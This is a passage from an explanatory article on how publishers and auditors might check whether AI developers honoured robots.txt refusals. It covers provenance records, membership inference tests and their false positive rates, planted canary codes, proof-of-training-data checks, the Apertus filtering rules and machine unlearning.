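| Lineage of synthetic data | Names the models that wrote it and their training data | Stop at the most recent model |
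| Link between manifest and training run | Ties the listed data to the finished model | Train on the list plus something else |

Only the first record is easy to get from someone other than the developer. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that a redirect can wipe out a preference that a site stated earlier, so even an archived robots.txt can mislead. If the magazine moved to a new domain in October, the auditor would need the files from both addresses. The auditor can partly check the developer's crawl logs against the magazine's server log, but only for crawlers that identified themselves accurately.

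A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. If a developer gives the auditor the hashes of its documents before training, it can't later swap one document for another without her noticing. But she can't tell from the hashes whether the developer left a document off the list. The hash of the magazine's web page also won't match the hash of the developer's copy once software has stripped out the menus and adverts, so the auditor needs the text itself.

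She also has to look for the magazine's text on other sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) filtered FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, by removing pages from sites whose robots.txt refused AI crawlers in January 2025. The share of documents containing a 50-word passage that also appeared in a New York Times article fell from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches came from articles that other sites had republished, so an auditor who checked only for nytimes.com would have missed them.

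Omitting a record is easier than forging one. If a developer buys a scraper's dataset and leaves it out of the manifest, every log, hash and contract the auditor sees can be genuine. The auditor's best chance of catching the omission is to compare records kept by different departments. For instance, the accounts may show a payment to a data broker that matches nothing in the manifest.

Synthetic data gives an auditor more records to check. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from three of its older models, so an auditor would also need the training records of all three, and of any models that had generated training text for them. Many developers may not have such records. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) argued in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that no complete system for recording provenance existed, and that collections built from hundreds of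 smaller datasets often lose information about the original sources.

### Testing the model from outside

Without access to any of this, the magazine can only test the model. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues set out the basic problem of deciding, by querying a model, whether a given record was in its training data. They tested the idea on commercial classification services from Google and Amazon, using data that included hospital discharge records.

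Tests of whether a language model was trained on a text usually start with the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. Training on a text tends to lower its loss, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was a "member" of the training set. It is hard to decide what counts as unusually low, because a page of clichés will have a low loss even if the model never trained on it.

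The most reliable way to check whether a model was trained on a text is to train many similar models, some with the text and some without, and compare their losses on it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues did this at a larger scale than anyone before in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on parts of C4 and using 128 of them as references for each test.

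The results were modest. Researchers often score these tests by the chance that a randomly chosen member ranks above a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When the models went through their data once, as is common in large training runs, the score stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repetition made members easier to detect, and the score for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Developers who remove duplicates therefore probably also make their training data harder to detect.

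Nobody outside a frontier developer can train 128 copies of its model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that takes much less computation because it needs no new models. The test concentrates on the words that the model predicts wrongly, since a model may predict easy words well whether or not it trained on the text. The tester needs the probability that the model gives to each token and a comparable reference model, ideally the one from which the developer fine-tuned the target, so a magazine that can only type questions into a chatbot cannot run the test.

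### The false positive rate

A test's false positive rate is how often it flags a text that was not in the training data. To persuade a judge, the magazine would have to show that this rate is low for its essay and this model.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the test's false positive rate can't be measured properly. Doing so would mean training the same model again without the essay, preferably many times, and seeing how often the test still flagged the essay. The magazine doesn't know what else was in the training set and couldn't afford the computing even if it did. The argument is convincing for closed models, but for a fully open one the main obstacle is cost.

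As a shortcut, researchers have often measured false positives on texts published after the developer stopped collecting data, since those can't be in the training data. But newer texts differ from older ones in other ways. An article from 2026 mentions people and events that don't appear in training data collected up to 2024, so a model trained on that data predicts the article less accurately than one from 2022, even if neither was in its training data. According to Hayes and colleagues, earlier work that reported scores of around 0.8 relied on comparisons of this kind, and the same tests often did barely better than guessing under controlled conditions.

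A site that has refused AI crawlers could easily make this mistake, because the refusal divides its pages by date. Suppose the magazine finds that the model predicts essays published before 1 September better than those published afterwards. This pattern could appear even if the developer had never used the site, so it doesn't prove that the developer used the older essays and then respected the refusal.

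Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the problem, but it leaves few texts to test. The developer may also have crawled the site long before its official cutoff, so that none of these texts are in the training data.

Copies also complicate membership tests. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that these tests often flag texts that only resemble one in the training set. They imagined an auditor presenting such a result in court, and a developer discrediting it by showing how often the test went wrong on similar texts. The problem remained in 2026, when *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* described exact membership as a "blurred target", because a text outside the training set may overlap heavily with one inside it. If the developer trained on an aggregator's copy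 of the essay, a test could flag the magazine's version even though the developer had dropped every page from example.com.

### When few pages are members

Even a known false positive rate can mislead when few of the tested pages are members, meaning pages in the training data. Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 pages from sites that refused, and the developer trained on 1,000 of them. Her test catches 20% of members and wrongly flags 5% of non-members, about what one could expect from a test that scores 0.7. It would flag 200 members and 4,950 non-members, so about 96% of the flagged pages would not have been in the training data.

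| | 1% of pages are members | 50% of pages are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Members flagged (20%) | 200 | 10,000 |
| Non-members flagged (5%) | 4,950 | 2,500 |
| Share of flagged pages that are members | 3.9% | 80% |

If a fraction *p* of the pages are members, and the test flags a fraction *t* of members and *f* of non-members, the share of flagged pages that are members is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is small, false alarms outnumber correct flags. A single flag is therefore weaker evidence against a developer that has honoured more refusals, because *p* is lower.

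The auditor could set a stricter threshold, but she would also miss more members. If 0.1% of non-members and 1% of members passed it, she would flag 99 pages wrongly and 10 correctly. Hayes and colleagues drew their texts from a pool in which about half were members, and even there, 287 of the 1,000 texts their test ranked highest were non-members.

Testing a whole collection at once can help, because many weak signals add up. This approach, called dataset inference, compares how well a model predicts the texts an author published with how well it predicts similar ones she held back. A newspaper might show that a model predicts the paper's published articles better than its unpublished drafts.

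Zhang and colleagues raise two objections. A final article is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model might predict it better even without training on it. Publishing an article also changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because of the reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about him. Most essays have much less influence than Harry Potter, so the second objection is weaker for the magazine, but the magazine would have to show that.

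### Planted markers and verbatim output

A site can avoid these problems by preparing before it is crawled. The magazine could pick one code at random from a list of 10,000 and hide it in the essay's page, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. After the model is released, the magazine could measure its loss on all 10,000 codes and rank the codes by loss.

If the developer didn't train on the page, nothing distinguishes the real code from the other 9,999, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it finishes in the top 10 is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule that, with *N* possible codes, the false positive rate for a place in the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*. The test doesn't require retraining the model, but the magazine has to choose the code at random and make it meaningless, so that nobody quotes or discusses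 it.

The magazine could also change the code on the day it refuses. If the model later ranked the new code near the top, that would be good evidence that someone had copied the page after 1 September, which comparing old and new essays can't establish. It wouldn't show who copied it, since an aggregator may have republished the page with the hidden code intact.

If the code doesn't stand out, the developer may still have ignored the refusal. Its cleaning software may have removed hidden text, or the model may have retained nothing from a string that appeared only once in its training data. Ranking the codes also requires the model's probabilities, which may not be available through a chatbot.

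A publisher can also watermark its text by using software that slightly favours certain words according to a secret key. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers can detect training on watermarked text with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. But 5% is far more than any magazine contributes to a large model's training text, and writers may not want software to alter their wording.

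The most persuasive evidence is a long, distinctive passage that the model reproduces from a short prompt, because it is very unlikely to do so by chance. GEMA used evidence of this kind against OpenAI in Munich. The tester should turn off web search, because otherwise the assistant may have fetched the page. A summary is much weaker evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues note that it could have learned enough from Wikipedia to do so.

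Verbatim output also doesn't show where or when the developer got the text. Its absence is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the text. Hayes and colleagues estimated that, of the texts their test had correctly identified as training data, even the easiest to extract would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Developers can also train a model in a way that prevents long quotations, so it may have learned from the essay without being able to reproduce it.

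### Tying the data to the training run

An auditor with full access has a different problem. She may have an accurate-looking manifest and a finished model, and no proof that the one produced the other. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named this problem "Proof-of-Training-Data" and proposed a set of checks, building on earlier work that let someone prove they had trained a model themselves. In outline:

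1. The developer hashes every document in the training set and combines the hashes into a single number, the seed.
2. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing one document would scramble the whole order.
3. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular points during training.
4. The auditor receives the data, the code and the checkpoints. She tests whether each checkpoint predicts the documents that came just before it unusually well, as it should, because models fit recent training data most closely.
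5. Where something looks wrong, she repeats that stretch of training and compares her result with the developer's next checkpoint.

The fourth step needs only a sample. Choi and colleagues tested 1% of the documents in each stretch of training and estimated that their new checks cost 1.3% as much as the original training. For a training run that cost $1 billion, that would be about $13 million. The auditor would also have to pay for repeating stretches of training and need hardware capable of doing so. Rerunning everything would be impractical because a government would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audited combined.

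Those figures are extrapolations. The main experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and the largest model Choi and colleagues examined had about 1 billion. They write that the method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows the data in advance. A developer also can't add this protection to a model it has already trained, because the seed has to be set before training.

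For the magazine, the more serious weakness is that the method misses small additions. The auditor can't test for documents she doesn't know about. In the experiments, repeating a stretch of training exposed a developer who had secretly added 5% of a different kind of text to it, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method "cannot yet detect copyright violations". If the magazine had published 10,000 essays of 2,000 tokens each, its archive would make up about 0.00013% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. The method is better suited to a regulator who wants to know whether a developer hid a large body of hacking manuals.

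A cryptographic proof could in theory guarantee that a particular dataset produced a particular model. In 2023 Choi and colleagues judged the available methods too slow to be practical, and *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) described research on such proofs as being at an early stage. Confidentiality is another obstacle. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed that a public data trust should require developers to provide encrypted checkpoints to show that they had used no other data, but acknowledged that companies might be reluctant to reveal them.

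### Models that honour refusals

Some developers avoid much of this by publishing nearly everything. The most ambitious example is Apertus, a family of models. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, led its development with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first two models, released in September 2025, have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens.

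*Apertus* (2025) applied refusals retroactively. The team ranked web domains by how much text they supplied and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. It downloaded the robots.txt files of those still online in January 2025 and looked for rules against AI crawlers. If a site refused, the team removed the blocked pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

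Under this rule, a publisher that refused in 2024 also withdrew pages that Common Crawl had copied in 2015. The rule still treats silence as permission, so pages from sites with no robots.txt file stayed in. Pages from small sites outside the top two million presumably stayed in too, even if those sites refused AI crawlers.

The filtering for Lucie-7B, a French-led model, was stricter about missing robots.txt files. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes dropping pages from its two large web collections if the site disallowed CCBot in July 2024 or had no robots.txt.

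The choice matters even more for images. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes adding images and audio to the models. For one large collection of illustrated web pages, excluding only the sites known to refuse removed about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt the team had on record would have removed about 96%. So for nearly all of that collection, the team relied on not having found a refusal.

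Some image datasets, like CommonPool, list only the image's own URL. For these, Xu and colleagues record that they could not filter by domain, instead of treating the hosting company as the owner. This is less protective than discarding the images, but outsiders can see where the filter didn't apply.

Anyone can check much of this, because the team publishes its list of datasets with their versions and licences, its filtering software, the training code and intermediate checkpoints. The magazine could search the data for its own pages without asking anyone, and an auditor with enough computing power could try to repeat part of the training. The auditor would still have to trust that the team had listed every dataset, although a hidden one would be harder to explain away when the rest is public.

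### What compliance costs

Fan and colleagues, three of whom later led the work on Apertus 1.5, measured how much worse a model gets when its makers honour refusals. They trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one with the refused pages and one without. In a second experiment, they continued training a model that had been trained only on permitted pages, with and without refused pages from leading sites in a particular field. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, for the second experiment, uses the longer version, which reached 1.7 trillion tokens.

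| Field | Test | Without refused pages | With refused pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (from scratch) | Average of ten tests | 42.8 | 42.5 |
| News | Questions from Reuters articles | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| Medicine | Questions from biomedical papers | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Public health and science | Fact-checking questions | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Maths and science | Science exam questions | 90.0 | 90.0 |

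In the last four rows, the added pages came from news sites, medical sites (two rows), and maths and science sites, in that order. Only medicine shows a consistent loss, of about two points. This may be partly because the refused medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, while the news sites supplied about 1 billion. Among the models trained from scratch, the one without the refused pages was also worse at two narrower skills, answering questions about facts from tables and lists and resisting false statements written to fool it.

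Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had refused. The general average barely changed, at 42.6. They suggest that republished articles and other sources made up for the loss.

Honouring refusals does little harm to a model's performance partly because a refusal excludes a web address but leaves many copies of the text and its facts elsewhere, which should concern publishers. If developers also found and removed the copies, performance might fall further. The loss might also be greater for larger models, which memorise more, or now that more sites refuse than in January 2025. Still, the results weaken the claim that a developer must ignore robots.txt to build a competent general model.

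### Removal after training

Filtering works only before training. Once a model has trained on an essay, each later update starts from parameters that the essay has already changed slightly, so reversing one step would not remove its contribution.

The sure way to remove the essay is to retrain the model without it. A developer that had kept its checkpoints and the order of its data could restart from the last checkpoint before the essay, but if the essay came a tenth of the way through, this would save only a tenth of the work. A company won't retrain for each of thousands of sites that refuse at different times.

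Researchers have looked for methods that take less computation than retraining. These methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never trained on certain data. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues warned in their paper on provenance that these methods often failed to remove the information completely or damaged the model in other ways. A developer can also filter the model's output to block quotations from the essay, but this doesn't change the model's parameters.

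Even Apertus has this problem. Suppose the magazine first refused AI crawlers in March 2025, two months after the team collected its robots.txt files. The first version of Apertus could have been trained on the essay. Under the rule Xu and colleagues describe, the team would leave the essay out of the new data for version 1.5. But the team built version 1.5 by continuing to train the first version, so version 1.5 started with whatever the first had learned from the essay.

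A developer that claims to have removed the essay also has to prove it. Membership inference can't provide that proof, because it would give the same result for a model that has lost all trace of the essay as for one that never retained a detectable trace.
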